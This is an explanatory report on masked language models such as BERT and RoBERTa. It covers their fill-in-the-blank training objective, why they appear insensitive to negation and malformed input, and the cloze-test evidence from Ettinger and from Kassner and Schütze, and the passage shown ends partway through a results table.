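# Negation and malformed input in masked language models

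## How masked language models are trained, and what counts as negation and malformed input

A masked language model is a neural network that learns from text by filling in blanks. In masked language modelling (MLM), a training program hides some of the words in a passage, and the network predicts each hidden word from the words on both sides of it. The best-known example is BERT, a Google model that Devlin, Chang and colleagues described in *BERT* (2018). RoBERTa, from Facebook, followed a year later. Both are encoders, which turn a whole text into vectors (lists of numbers) and do not write text the way a chatbot does. Developers usually train them further for a single job, such as sorting reviews into positive and negative. From 2019 onwards, researchers reported that these models often filled a blank with the same word whether or not the sentence contained "not", and that classifiers built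 on them gave high-confidence answers to text that made no sense.

Encoders are still widely used in 2026, mostly because they are cheap to run, although the strongest language models are not encoders. According to *Bekko Embedding* (2026), their main jobs are classification, picking out names in text, and search, where they cut a large collection of documents down to a short list of candidates. *Building Better Encoder-only Cross-Encoders* (2026) examines their use in re-ordering such lists. Teams also still train new encoders from scratch, as in *Pretraining and Benchmarking Modern Encoders for Latvian* (2026). On 9 July 2026 the most downloaded model on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, was the small encoder all-MiniLM-L6-v2, with 255.4 million downloads (Friedman, *Reading Hugging Face’s Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets*). Downloads don't measure the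 number of users, since an automated system can fetch the same file many times. According to *UltraBERT* (2026), newer encoders have mostly kept BERT's training objective and its share of hidden words, so a search query that contains a negation, such as "hotels without a pool", may well be processed by a model trained much like BERT.

### One sentence through BERT's training

Before text reaches BERT, a tokenizer called WordPiece splits it into pieces from a fixed vocabulary of 30,000. WordPiece works from left to right and takes the longest matching piece at each step, a procedure that *Tokenization as Finite-State Transduction* (2024) sets out formally. It keeps common words whole and splits rarer ones. The sentence "penguins are flightless birds", adapted from an example by Devlin and colleagues, becomes six pieces: penguin, ##s, are, flight, ##less, birds. The two hash signs mark a piece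 that continues a word.

Each piece then gets a vector, the sum of three vectors that the network learns: one for the piece itself, one for the segment it belongs to (BERT can take two texts at once), and one for its position. The position vector is needed because the transformer, the type of network BERT uses, has no built-in record of word order, as Chang and Bergen (2023) explain in *Language Model Behavior*. Without it, "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" would be the same set of pieces. The position vector makes word order available to BERT, however much the network uses it. A stack of layers, 12 in the base version and 24 in the large one, then mixes the vectors so that each carries information about the words before and after it.

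Because the network looks at the text on both sides of a word, it could find the word it has to predict in its own input, so the training program masks some of the text. It picks 15% of the positions at random, or about one piece in a six-piece sentence. It replaces 80% of the picked pieces with a placeholder, MASK, replaces 10% with a random piece from the vocabulary, and leaves the last 10% unchanged. If it picks "birds" in "penguin ##s are flight ##less birds", the network receives "penguin ##s are flight ##less MASK" eight times in ten, something like "penguin ##s are flight ##less apple" one time in ten, and the original sentence one time in ten. In every case the right answer is "birds".

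Training includes random and unchanged pieces because the placeholder never appears when the model is used on a real task. Since any piece could be wrong, the network has to build a useful vector for all of them. As a side effect, BERT is trained on slightly corrupted text throughout, with random pieces making up 1.5% of its input. The exact split does not seem to matter much. When Devlin and colleagues used the placeholder every time, accuracy on a standard inference test after further training was 84.3%, compared with 84.2% for the usual mixture.

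At each picked position the network gives a probability to every piece in the vocabulary. The loss, the number that training tries to lower, is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct piece. If "birds" gets 0.6, the loss is 0.51; if it gets 0.05, the loss is 3.00. Over a whole text:

L = −(1/n) Σ log p(xᵢ | x̃)

The sum runs over the n picked positions, xᵢ is the original piece at position i, and x̃ is the text after the replacements. Descriptions of BERT often give the plain sum, though Devlin and colleagues take the mean, which only rescales it. Pieces outside the 15% add nothing to the loss, and the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) also leaves them out. Most occurrences of "not" therefore matter only as context for guessing some other word. Training repeats this for a million steps, each on 256 sequences of up to 512 pieces. After each step, an optimiser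 adjusts the whole network to reduce the loss.

BERT was trained at the same time on a second task, next-sentence prediction. It received two stretches of text and had to predict whether the second followed the first (true half the time) or came from elsewhere in the corpus. The loss for this task was added to the loss for predicting masked words.

Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019), in *RoBERTa*, kept BERT's architecture and fill-in-the-blank loss but changed other parts of the training. They dropped next-sentence prediction, which turned out not to help, and used much larger batches and more than 160 gigabytes of text, compared with BERT's 16. BERT was trained on ten masked versions of each passage, prepared in advance, and saw each version four times. RoBERTa's training masks a passage afresh each time it comes up. RoBERTa also splits text differently, using a vocabulary of 50,000 pieces built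 from bytes, which can represent any string, including typos. If a result holds for both models, next-sentence prediction or a shortage of text is unlikely to explain it, though their shared objective still could.

### From blanks to a classifier

A developer turns the pretrained network into a classifier by adding one layer on top and continuing to train it on labelled examples, which is called fine-tuning. BERT puts a special classification token at the start of every input, and the final vector at that position, C, represents the whole text. The new layer is a matrix W with one row for each label. The label probabilities are softmax(CWᵀ), where softmax turns a set of scores into positive numbers that add up to one.

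Much of the evidence on negation and scrambled text comes from natural language inference (NLI), where the model classifies whether one sentence entails a second, contradicts it, or is neutral to it. Training the base version of BERT for this task adds 2,304 weights (three labels times vectors of 768 numbers) and also adjusts its existing 110 million. The three label probabilities always sum to one, so without a fourth label for input that is not a sentence, the classifier can at most spread its probability evenly over the three.

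### Negation

In logic, negation is a simple operation that makes a true statement false and a false one true. Applying it twice restores the original truth value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Negation* (2015) starts from this account. For example, "a robin is a bird" is true, so "a robin is not a bird" is false.

Negation in ordinary language does not always produce the exact opposite of a statement. "Socrates isn't wise" is the exact opposite of "Socrates is wise", and one of the two must be true, assuming Socrates exists. But "Socrates is wise" and "Socrates is unwise" can both be false, because a man of middling judgement is neither. *Negation-Instance Based Evaluation of End-to-End Negation Resolution* (2021) also points out that "she is not unhappy" does not mean that she is happy. A test that treats every negation as an exact opposite will have some wrong answers in its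 answer key.

The word, phrase or affix that expresses a negation is its cue. Tan and Blanco (2026) use 214 English cues in *Not all Negation Cues are Equal*. Of these, 36 are single words ("not", "never", "without", "forbid"), 11 are longer expressions ("no longer", "rather than"), and 167 are affixal, meaning the negation is part of a word ("uncomfortable", "careless", "impossible"). Some cues are used much more often than others. In their Wikipedia corpus, "not" makes up 42% of single-word cue occurrences, while "unable", the most common affixal cue, makes up 10% of affixal ones. Most tests of negation use "not" and one or two other cues, so they cover the most frequent cue well but hardly cover the rarer ones.

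How often negation appears in training text depends on the source. Tan and Blanco cite estimates that it occurs in over 28% of sentences in books, 27% in conversation and about 9% in Wikipedia. About three quarters of BERT's training text, 2.5 billion words out of 3.3 billion, came from Wikipedia.

Affixal cues pose a separate problem because tokenizers are not designed to recognize prefixes and may not keep them as separate pieces. *Revisiting subword tokenization* (Truong, Otmakhova and colleagues, 2024) compared how different models split such words. BERT splits "anticlinal" into anti, clin, al, which preserves the prefix, while RoBERTa's split into antic, l, inal does not. Even the best tokenizer tested kept the negative affix as a separate piece in only about 75% of cases. The smaller models fine-tuned in the study still distinguished negated words from others with over 93% accuracy,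 so a model can learn what a word means even when its prefix is badly split.

A model also has to identify which part of the sentence the cue applies to, because it could detect every "not" and still apply it to the wrong clause. *Probing structural constraints of negation in Pretrained Language Models* (Kletz, Candito and Amsili, 2024) defines this part, the scope of the negation, as the area whose truth value the cue reverses. In "I'm not going anywhere but my brother will leave Spain", the scope ends before "but", so the brother is still leaving. Grammar usually determines the scope, but some sentences are ambiguous. "Kim did not go to the party because Bob was there" can mean that Bob kept Kim away, or that Kim went for some other reason.

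### Malformed input

Malformed input is text that is scrambled, incomplete, misspelled or ungrammatical. Here is what each does to "the dog is not in the garden":

| Sort | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Scrambled | All the words are there, in the wrong order | garden not the in is dog the |
| Incomplete | Words or phrases are missing | the dog is not in |
| Misspelled | Letters are missing, added, replaced or swapped | teh dog is not in the gardne |
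| Ungrammatical | The words are real but break a rule of grammar | the dog are not in the garden |

Researchers produce most of this damage with programs, which lets them control how much they do. Gupta, Kvernadze and Srikumar (2021), in *BERT & Family Eat Word Salad*, shuffled sentences until no words that had been next to each other still were. To make incomplete text, they deleted the half of the words that mattered least to the model's prediction. Crowd workers found 94% of the shuffled sentences and 86% of the cut ones incomprehensible, against 8% of the untouched originals. Misspellings and grammatical slips usually do far less harm, and the examples in the last two rows of the table are still readable.

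### When an answer should change

A good model should keep its answer when the input is slightly damaged but the meaning survives, and change its answer or decline to give one when the meaning is reversed or destroyed. Niu and Bansal (2018) named the two failures in *Adversarial Over-Sensitivity and Over-Stability Strategies for Dialogue Models*. An over-sensitive model changes its answer when it should not, and an over-stable model keeps its answer when it should not.

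The size of an edit does not determine whether a model's predictions should change. Replacing one letter in "the dog is not in the garden" can produce "the dog is now in the garden", a well-formed sentence with the opposite meaning, and deleting "not" also reverses the meaning. Swapping two letters in "garden" creates a misspelling but leaves the intended meaning intact.

Recent robustness tests mostly require a model to give the same answer when errors in the input leave its content intact. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) adds misspellings and corrupted words at five levels of severity, checks that the problem's content is intact, and requires the same answer at every level. The check is necessary because, as *Individual and Combined Effects of Synthetic ESL-Style and Typographical Variation* (2026) warns, typing errors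 at its heavier settings may remove information the task depends on. Once that information is gone, giving the same answer is no longer desirable.

For the second demand, Gupta and colleagues define a destructive transformation. Let f be the rule that assigns each input x its correct label. A change π is destructive if f(π(x)) is undefined, meaning that none of the task's labels is correct any more. They measure agreement, the share of inputs whose predicted label stays the same after the change. On their account, if a task has three labels, a reliable model's agreement should be no higher than chance, 33%, and the model should give each label a probability of about a third on the changed inputs.

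That standard is stricter than the evidence supports. The crowd workers judged whether a sentence was comprehensible, but they weren't asked to guess its label. A shuffled film review containing "dreadful" is not a sentence, but most people could still guess the reviewer's opinion correctly. High agreement on scrambled text is a more serious problem when the label depends on who did what to whom.

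A model can be both too sensitive to small changes in its input and not sensitive enough to large ones. *AES Systems Are Both Overstable And Oversensitive* (2021) reports both faults in automatic essay scorers, and its tests included a scorer built on BERT. Good results on typos therefore do not show that a model handles nonsense well.

This report tests the claim that BERT "does not 'understand' negation and is insensitive to malformed input", which comes from *A Primer in BERTology* (2020), a survey of more than 150 studies of BERT by Rogers, Kovaleva and Rumshisky. For the claim about malformed input, they cited work by Allyson Ettinger, reporting that BERT's predictions did not change when words were shuffled, sentences were cut short, or subjects and objects were removed. Whether Ettinger found this is a separate question. They contrasted the claim with other studies that credit BERT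 with considerable knowledge of syntax, and suggested that either this knowledge is incomplete or BERT does not need it for its tasks. They thought the second explanation more likely.

Both halves of the claim are about over-stability, meaning that the model's answer stays the same when "not" reverses the meaning or scrambling destroys it. Typos mostly test for the opposite fault, oversensitivity, so poor performance on misspelled input is evidence against calling the model "insensitive". The claim also doesn't specify whether "BERT" means the pretrained network or a classifier fine-tuned from it. Chang and Bergen excluded fine-tuned models from their survey because fine-tuning can make a network learn the quirks of one dataset, and even lose grammatical information it learned in pretraining.

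## What the training objective does and does not reward

Apart from BERT's next-sentence task, masked language models are trained to lower the average loss on hidden words. The training pressure to use "not" therefore depends on how much "not" helps the model guess other words, which information theory can measure exactly.

### What ignoring "not" costs

Take two predictors, both of which make the best possible guesses from what they have. One has the whole context. The other has everything except the polarity of the sentence, meaning whether it is affirmative or negated. Write X for the hidden word, N for the polarity and C for the rest of the context. The average loss of an ideal predictor equals the entropy H of the hidden word, which is the uncertainty that remains given the predictor's information. The gap between the two is

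H(X | C) − H(X | C, N) = I(X; N | C)

The right-hand side is the mutual information between the hidden word and polarity, given the rest of the context. Mutual information is symmetric, so the gap also equals the amount by which learning the word would reduce uncertainty about polarity:

I(X; N | C) = H(N | C) − H(N | C, X) ≤ H(N | C) ≤ H(N)

A word can't remove more uncertainty about polarity than there was to begin with, so ignoring polarity raises the average loss by at most the entropy of polarity. That entropy is small if nearly every context is affirmative, and smaller still if the rest of the text indicates the polarity. Tan and Blanco trained a simple logistic regression on about 6,000 examples. Given only one sentence, it predicted better than chance whether the next would contain a negation.

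Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2% of the contexts for some blank are negated, and that the rest of the context doesn't indicate which ones. The hidden word is "bird" with probability 0.9 in affirmative contexts and 0.4 in negated ones. All other words count as a single alternative.

| | Affirmative (98%) | Negated (2%) | Best guess without polarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| "bird" | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.89 |
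| any other word | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.11 |
| Extra loss from ignoring polarity | 0.0008 bits | 1.01 bits | |

A bit is the uncertainty in one fair coin toss, or 0.69 in the natural-logarithm units of the earlier loss figures. The extra loss on a negated blank is 0.4 log₂(0.4/0.89) + 0.6 log₂(0.6/0.11), or 1.01 bits. Averaged over all blanks, the extra loss is 0.98 × 0.0008 + 0.02 × 1.01, or about 0.02 bits. This average cannot exceed the entropy of a 2% event, which is 0.14 bits. A network that ignored "not" would therefore have an average loss of 0.50 bits instead of 0.48, a difference that is easy to miss on a training curve. But on negated blanks, it would typically give the correct word half the probability that a network using "not" could give it.

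The training objective gives a model a small incentive to use polarity, and only a predictor that does so reaches the minimum loss. An ideal masked model would therefore be sensitive to negation. If BERT isn't, its limited size and training have kept it from reaching that minimum.

Even the ideal model might keep "bird" as its first choice in the negated sentence, because it gives "bird" a probability of 0.4 and may spread the remaining 0.6 thinly over hundreds of words. A test that counts an unchanged top answer as a failure would mark the ideal model wrong. Comparing probabilities would show a drop from 0.9 to 0.4.

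The penalty for ignoring negation also varies a great deal from blank to blank. In "there isn't ___ milk", the negation makes "any" far more likely, and according to Chang and Bergen, masked models give higher probability to words like "any" where an earlier "not" permits them. So the objective rewards a network for registering "not" at some blanks, even if using it helps little when the blank is a noun like "bird".

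Real networks may also be unable to use information that is available in principle. O'Connor and Andreas (2021), in *What Context Features Can Transformer Language Models Use?*, give the example of a hashed password, which in theory identifies the password but doesn't help anyone guess it in practice. They measured usable information by training models with and without some feature of the context and comparing the losses, as in the comparison above but with real networks instead of ideal ones. Deleting everything but the nouns from distant context removed less than 15% of the usable information it supplied. Shuffling words within groups of three, which can turn "dog bites man" into "man bites dog", removed 14% for the first 256 word pieces that followed. The experiments used left-to-right models in the style of GPT-2 and left the nearest text intact. The result suggests that a "not" several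 sentences back helps a predictor little, but it doesn't show how much a "not" two words away helps.

### Likely text and true text

The ideal model gives each word a probability equal to how often people write it in a given context. Truth affects these probabilities only insofar as people tend to write true things. Models also learn falsehoods that people believe. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022) point out in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* that a model can produce false output even if everyone who wrote its training text was sincere.

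Negated sentences show the difference. In *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, Kassner and Schütze (2019) found that the top completions of "The capital of X is not ___" were "listed", "known" and "mentioned". They considered these appropriate, since people write such sentences more often than they write that some country's capital is not Paris.

A model's answer to "A robin is not a ___" is harder to judge. "Tree" would make the sentence true, but hardly anyone writes that a robin is not a tree. Someone could easily write that a robin is not a bird of prey, and then "bird" is the correct word for the blank. *What BERT is not* (Ettinger, 2019) makes the test fairer by putting a full stop after the blank, which rules out that continuation. The test still scores whether the completed sentence is true, which the training objective never did. A model can therefore fail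 such a test while predicting text well, and it can pass on some sentences because they are common.

### Rival explanations for ignoring "not"

Ettinger found that in simple category sentences, BERT always assigned a higher probability to the false completion after "not". Kassner and Schütze found much the same with "Birds cannot ___", which BERT completed with "fly". Researchers have offered several explanations, some of which are compatible with each other.

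#### Negation is rare

Kassner and Schütze suspected that negated sentences occur too seldom in training text. Measured shares run from under 9% to about 30% of sentences.

| Text | Sentences with negation | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 8.7% | automatic detector |
| Biomedical abstracts | 13.5% | by hand |
| Questions | 15.8–20.2% | automatic detector |
| OntoNotes (largely news) | 17.1% | automatic detector |
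| Product and other reviews | 18.0% | by hand |
| Conan Doyle's fiction | 22.2% | by hand |
| Book reviews | 22.6% | automatic detector |
| Customer-service tweets | 26% | word list |
| Spoken conversation | 27.4% | automatic detector |
| Books | 28.5% | automatic detector |
| Film reviews | 29.0% | automatic detector |
| Written conversation | 29.9% | automatic detector |

Most of the detector figures come from *An Analysis of Natural Language Inference Benchmarks through the Lens of Negation* (Hossain, Kovatchev and colleagues, 2020). The range for questions comes from *An Analysis of Negation in Natural Language Understanding Corpora* (Hossain, Chinnappa and Blanco, 2022). The hand counts come from *Negation-Instance Based Evaluation of End-to-End Negation Resolution*, and the count for tweets comes from *Using Structured Representation and Data* (2019).

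The methods differ in what they count as negation. The 2022 paper's detector counts "impossible", "careless" and "deny" as well as "not", so the share of sentences containing "not" is lower than the share it reports. Word lists can overcount. Annotators checked 2,921 apparent cues in the tweets and found that 247 were not negations.

Negation is still not rare in absolute terms. A quarter of BERT's training text came from books and the rest from Wikipedia. If those books resembled the ones in the table, about one in seven of all training sentences contained a negation. At 22 words per sentence, that is some 20 million negated sentences.

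The incentive is also larger at these rates than in the 2% example. With the same invented word probabilities, ignoring polarity raises the loss by an average of 0.08 bits per blank at Wikipedia's 8.7% and 0.19 bits at the 28.5% for books. These figures overstate the incentive, because a negation somewhere in a sentence often has no bearing on the hidden word. The negated form of a particular fact may well be rare, even in a corpus with millions of negations, which can still have nothing about what robins are not.

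#### Negated sentences leave the blank open

Ettinger's explanation is that negation is often a poor guide to the next word. "A robin is a ___" points to "bird", while "A robin is not a ___" allows almost any noun. A network trained to predict will use the most reliable cues, and "not" isn't one of them. BERT does use other short grammatical words when they predict well, which supports this explanation. After "A hammer is an", its guesses nearly always began with a vowel, as "an" requires, and included "object", "instrument" and "axe".

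However, this explanation is weaker than it looks, because an open blank makes the right word hard to predict but still lets training strongly penalize a high probability on the wrong one. If negated contexts in the earlier example contained "bird" only 1% of the time, with the rest spread over thousands of nouns, ignoring "not" would add about 3 bits of loss per negated blank instead of 1. The learning signal would be noisy because negated sentences would favour different nouns, but nearly all of them would lower the probability of "bird". Weak constraint can therefore explain a vague answer to "A robin is not a ___", but not a confident "bird".

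#### People deny what someone might believe

Speakers usually negate a statement when somebody expected it to be true, as when they say "the shop isn't open" to someone who thought it was. Philosophers have long considered negative statements inferior to affirmative ones. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Plato held that they are less specific and less informative. In a forced-choice experiment, *Pragmatic reasoning in context* (2024), adults picked a negative sentence more often after a context designed to lead up to one.

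If people use "not" to deny what others expect, the same words will often appear both with and without it. *On Positivity Bias in Negative Reviews* (2021) found this pattern in negative peer reviews, where negation came before positive words about 20 times as often as before negative words. Reviewers write "not convincing" but hardly ever "not unconvincing". In negative Yelp reviews, about one positive word in twelve followed a negation. Training on such text therefore tends to reward a network for completing both "the argument is" and "the argument is not" with "convincing".

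This would greatly reduce the incentive. If "bird" instead has probability 0.85 in negated contexts and 0.9 in affirmative ones, ignoring "not" raises the average loss on each negated blank by only 0.017 bits, about a sixtieth of the original figure. The two accounts therefore differ on what the training text is like. Ignoring "not" raises the loss a lot if many different words could fill the blanks after it, but only a little if those blanks tend to take the same words as affirmative ones. Counting words in a corpus could settle which case is more common.

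Gubelmann and Handschuh (2022) took this pragmatic view of negation in *Context Matters* and reported much more optimistic results for pretrained models. But in a later replication, *The Self-Contained Negation Test Set* (2024), the large version of BERT passed a basic test of this kind and failed the controls, so its apparent sensitivity may have had little to do with negation.

#### Predictions lean on similar sentences

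Kassner and Schütze also proposed that the objective encourages a network to fill a blank by drawing on similar sentences from training. For "Birds cannot ___", the most similar sentence is often "Birds can ___", which differs by a few letters and has the opposite meaning. This explanation concerns how the network generalises, and it would apply even if negation were common and the incentive to learn it were large. The network would still have to store or infer something about a specific negated fact, and the nearest stored example would be affirmative.

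A model can't decline to answer in the fill-in-the-blank setup. BERT must distribute all its probability over the vocabulary even when it has no relevant evidence. The probability of its top answer was usually somewhat lower for the negated version of a prompt, but no single threshold separated valid answers to affirmative prompts from invalid answers to negated ones.

*Making Language Models Robust Against Negation* (2025) offers a broader hypothesis, that pretraining includes no task that models negation. This is consistent with training giving only a small average incentive to learn negation, but it is also consistent with several of the other accounts, so on its own it does little to distinguish between them.

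#### Text alone cannot teach meaning

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that a system trained only on form, such as text, cannot in principle learn meaning, which they take to be a relation between language and something outside it. In one thought experiment, a learner has access to all the Java code on GitHub but never sees a program run. They claim that it could not learn what running the code does. If they are right, training on a better mix of negated sentences would not address the basic problem.

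They conceded that code with unit tests, which state the output a program should give, might supply some of the missing connection. Wu, Merrill and colleagues (2022) based an experiment on this idea in *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning*. They trained a masked model like RoBERTa from scratch on formulas made of "true", "false", "and", "or" and "not". Each training string equated two formulas with the same truth value, such as (T ∧ F) = (F ∨ F), but never equated a formula with a bare T or F. Wu and colleagues then gave the model unseen formulas and blanks that it could fill correctly only by working out the formulas' truth values. It was right 95.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

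Fill-in-the-blank training can therefore teach a network to use "not" correctly, at least in logic, but the result depended on unusually helpful text. When the researchers left out strings that equated a formula with itself, a probe for equivalence fell to chance in a left-to-right model trained on the same kind of data. They also altered the language so that a "not" could change the meaning of symbols elsewhere in the formula. The masked model then dropped to 50.4%, while the left-to-right model scored 91.1%. The meanings of English words routinely depend on context, so the second result is at least as relevant to BERT as the first.

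The 2022 paper by Merrill and colleagues gives a theoretical reply. One sentence entails another if the second is true in every situation where the first is. Imagine speakers who choose at random among the sentences they believe. Then x entails y exactly when

p(xy) = p(xx)

that is, when a speaker who has just said x is as likely to go on to y as to repeat x. Repeating x is always an option, since the speaker believes it. Saying y is an option only if the speaker believes y too, so the two probabilities match only if y holds whenever x does. Merrill and colleagues prove a similar result for more realistic speakers, who try to be informative and brief as the philosopher Paul Grice described. With $ for the end of a text, the condition becomes

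p(xy) / p(x$) = p(yy) / p(y$)

Text could hold evidence about "not" even without any link to the world. People who have written "I have two cats" rarely continue with "I don't have a cat", so a perfect predictor would have to give that continuation a low probability.

The proof concerns an ideal model, and approaching it by counting would take an enormous amount of data. The researchers estimate that comparing four-word sentences takes about 10¹⁰ sentences, roughly the training data of GPT-3. Ten-word sentences take 10¹⁷, ten million times as much. A neural network might need less if it generalises well, and *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* (Merrill, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether some do. With probabilities from models such as GPT-2 and Llama 2, the test separated entailed from non-entailed sentences better than chance, but with its sign reversed. Entailed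 sentences were more likely than the theory allowed, apparently because people repeat and explain themselves. The original sign held for sentences built around "and" and "or". All the models were left-to-right, so the study is only indirect evidence about BERT.

These replies undercut the idea that Bender and Koller's view of meaning explains BERT's wrong answers. Text-only training can produce correct use of "not" under some conditions, so the explanation has to include something about BERT's size, the text it was trained on or how it was trained. The replies don't refute the view itself, since a network could use "not" correctly and still not understand it by Bender and Koller's definition.

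### What the objective rewards on malformed input

Masking damages every training passage, and the loss falls when the network recovers the original words. If "touchdown" appears near a blank, "football" is a good guess even when the words between them are missing. Training never rewards the network for reporting that a passage is too damaged to read.

A masked language model has no direct way to indicate that its input is malformed, because no token in its vocabulary means "invalid". The closest it can come is to spread its probability evenly across the vocabulary. The training objective rewards low confidence when a masked word in ordinary text is hard to guess, but it does not reward low confidence on kinds of text the model has never seen.

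The training loss is an average over training inputs. If P(x̃) is the probability that training produces the damaged passage x̃, that passage contributes P(x̃) times its loss. If P(x̃) is zero, the passage contributes nothing, so two networks with identical training loss can respond to it in completely different ways. Masking and random replacement leave the surviving words in their original places, so BERT's training included almost no fully shuffled sentences. Its response to them is a by-product of its architecture and of what it learned from normal text.

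The training objective rewards handling common misspellings, because people make them regularly in the training text. A model that infers the intended word from a typo will predict the surrounding words better, which lowers its loss. RoBERTa was trained on a large amount of web text, so it should have had more training on misspellings than BERT, whose text was mostly edited.

Word order also affects the loss, since grammar limits which words fit a blank. In Chang and Bergen's survey, language models mostly assigned higher probabilities to grammatical words than to ungrammatical ones, which they could hardly do if they ignored word order. A classifier's unchanged label on shuffled text is therefore poor evidence that the pretrained network ignores order. The network may have detected the shuffling even if the classification task didn't require that information.

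### Predictions that separate the explanations

Several of these accounts predict the same wrong answer to "A robin is not a ___", so more examples of that failure won't help show which of them is right. They make different predictions about what happens when researchers change the text, the context or the training.

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Small average incentive | The network learns to use "not" late in training, and sooner if negated blanks count for more in the loss | Extra weight on negated blanks makes no difference |
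| Rarity | More negated sentences, with the same objective, improve performance | The failure persists when half the sentences are negated |
| Open blanks | The network does well on new negated sentences that leave one likely word, and guesses vaguely elsewhere | It confidently repeats the affirmative answer in open sentences |
| Denial of plausible beliefs | A preceding sentence that makes the denial natural improves performance | The improvement disappears under controls |
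| Similar sentences | Errors are worst for facts that the training text often states affirmatively | Errors are just as common for invented facts with no familiar affirmative version |
| Form alone | No selection or arrangement of text produces correct use of "not" | Text-only training produces it for new sentences |

A context that makes a denial natural often also makes the missing word easier to guess, so an experiment has to vary the two separately. Natural-sounding sentences pose a similar problem. Ettinger found that BERT did much better on sentences like "Most smokers find that quitting isn't very ___", and thought the likely reason was that such statements are more frequent in training text. But fewer words plausibly fit the blanks in these sentences, which could also explain the result.

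The rarity of negation in training data probably doesn't fully explain the problem. Kassner and Schütze trained BERT on a small artificial corpus with equal numbers of affirmative and negative sentences, and it still generalised poorly. Much larger models have the problem too. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) found that recent ones gave the same answer to a question and its negation in 37–71% of cases.

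Tests can distinguish a network that fails to detect malformed input from one that detects it and makes a prediction anyway. If a network ignores word order, shuffling the words around a hidden word should barely change the probabilities it assigns for that word. It should also predict ordinary text no better than a network trained on shuffled sentences. If the problem is that training never covered such input, shuffling should change the probabilities, perhaps erratically, and a modest amount of training with an "invalid" label should be enough to teach a classifier to reject scrambled text.

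## Fill-in-the-blank tests of negation

The claim that BERT ignores "not" goes back to two test sets from 2019, one with fewer than a hundred sentences and one with more than 40,000. Both are cloze tests, in which a researcher hides one word and reads the probabilities the model gives to candidates for the blank. The model needs no further training for this, so the results describe the pretrained network rather than a classifier built from it.

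### Robins, hammers and smokers

Ettinger took her sentences from experiments on people. In 1983 Fischler and colleagues recorded electrical activity at the scalp while volunteers read simple statements about categories. Such recordings show a response called the N400 about 400 milliseconds after a word appears, and it is stronger when the word fits the context badly. Readers' brains responded as if they expected "bird" more than "tree" both after "A robin is a" and after "A robin is not a", even though "bird" makes the second sentence false.

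The N400 occurs early and sometimes doesn't match the answer the same people would give with time to think. Ettinger chose the sentences because of this mismatch. Quick predictions from association are wrong on them, so they can be used to test whether a language model makes the same errors.

Fischler's list has 18 subject nouns and nine categories. Ettinger paired each subject with its own category and with an unrelated one, and wrote every statement with and without "not", for 72 items in total. She replaced one noun, "bass", with "salmon" because "bass" has other meanings. In her July 2019 preprint, she named the set NEG-88, counting these 72 items and 16 more sentences. In the published version of 2020, she counted each of the 16 in four variants and renamed the set NEG-136, but the results are the same.

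In sentences without "not", both the base and large versions of BERT ranked the right category among their five most likely words for all 18 subjects. The right category was the most likely word for only 39% of subjects (base) and 44% (large), and in every other case the top word repeated the subject, as in "A daisy is a daisy". Ettinger then compared the probabilities of the two categories. Both models gave the true completion the higher probability in all 18 affirmative sentences and in none of the 18 negative ones.

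Some of BERT-large's top five predictions:

| Sentence | Most likely words |
|---|---|
| A robin is a ___ | bird, robin, person, hunter, pigeon |
| A robin is not a ___ | robin, bird, penguin, man, fly |
| A hammer is a ___ | hammer, tool, weapon, nail, device |
| A hammer is not a ___ | hammer, weapon, tool, gun, rock |

The lists overlap heavily but aren't identical. Adding "not" moves "bird" from first place to second and brings in "penguin" and "man", both of which make the sentence true. So "not" had some effect on BERT-large, though never enough to rank "tree" above "bird".

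The 16 further sentences come from a 2008 study by Nieuwland and Kuperberg, who suspected that Fischler's negative sentences were odd things to say. Half of theirs sound natural with a negation ("Most smokers find that quitting isn't very easy") and half don't ("Vitamins and proteins aren't very bad"). People seem to process negation more easily in contexts that suit it, as *Pragmatic reasoning in context* notes. The table shows the share of sentences in which BERT gave the true completion the higher probability.

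| | Natural, affirmative | Natural, negative | Less natural, affirmative | Less natural, negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 62.5% | 87.5% | 75% | 0% |
| BERT-large | 75% | 100% | 75% | 0% |

Each column covers only eight sentences, so the 100% means eight out of eight.

A little arithmetic gets more out of these scores. The same two words compete in the affirmative and the negative version, and if one is true in the first, the other is true in the second. A model that ignored "not" would therefore get exactly one version of each sentence right, and its two scores would add up to 100%. Let a be the share of affirmative versions it gets right and n the share of negative ones. Then

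a + n − 100% = helpful reversals − harmful reversals

A reversal is a sentence where adding "not" changes which of the two words the model gives a higher probability. The reversal is helpful if the model is right both with and without "not", and harmful if it is wrong both times.

BERT-large's result on the natural sentences is 75%, so "not" must have correctly reversed its ranking in at least six of the eight cases, which would be impossible for a model that always ignored negation. On the robin sentences the result is zero. Because every affirmative answer was right, this means "not" never reversed the ranking. On the less natural sentences the result is −25%. "Not" changed the ranking in two of those eight cases, but the model preferred a false completion both with and without it.

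The score of zero comes from only 18 negative sentences. A model that ranked the true word first in 15% of such sentences would still score zero about one time in twenty. The result therefore rules out good performance on simple category sentences, but not a low rate of success.

A perfect score can also overstate how well a model handles negation. BERT-large ranked the two scripted words correctly in the negative version of every natural sentence. Yet in one of these sentences, about a fast-food dinner on a first date, it suggested "good", "nice", "common" and "romantic" after "is very", and "nice", "good" and "romantic" after "isn't very".

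### Forty thousand negated facts

Kassner and Schütze tested negation on a much larger scale. They started from LAMA, a set of cloze questions that Petroni and colleagues published in 2019 to test which facts a language model has stored. Most of the questions come from templates, such as "X is owned by ___", filled with entries from a database. Kassner and Schütze added a negation by hand to each template, or to the question itself where there was no template. This gave them 42,867 negated questions to compare with the originals.

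They measured the share of pairs in which both versions got the same top answer. They also computed Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the model ranks the candidate words identically for both versions. They assumed that a question and its negation have no right answers in common, so high values would mean that the model fails to register "not".

| Facts | Questions | Same top answer, BERT-base | Same top answer, BERT-large | Rank correlation, BERT-large |
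|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place of birth | 2,937 | 11.2% | 20.1% | 0.88 |
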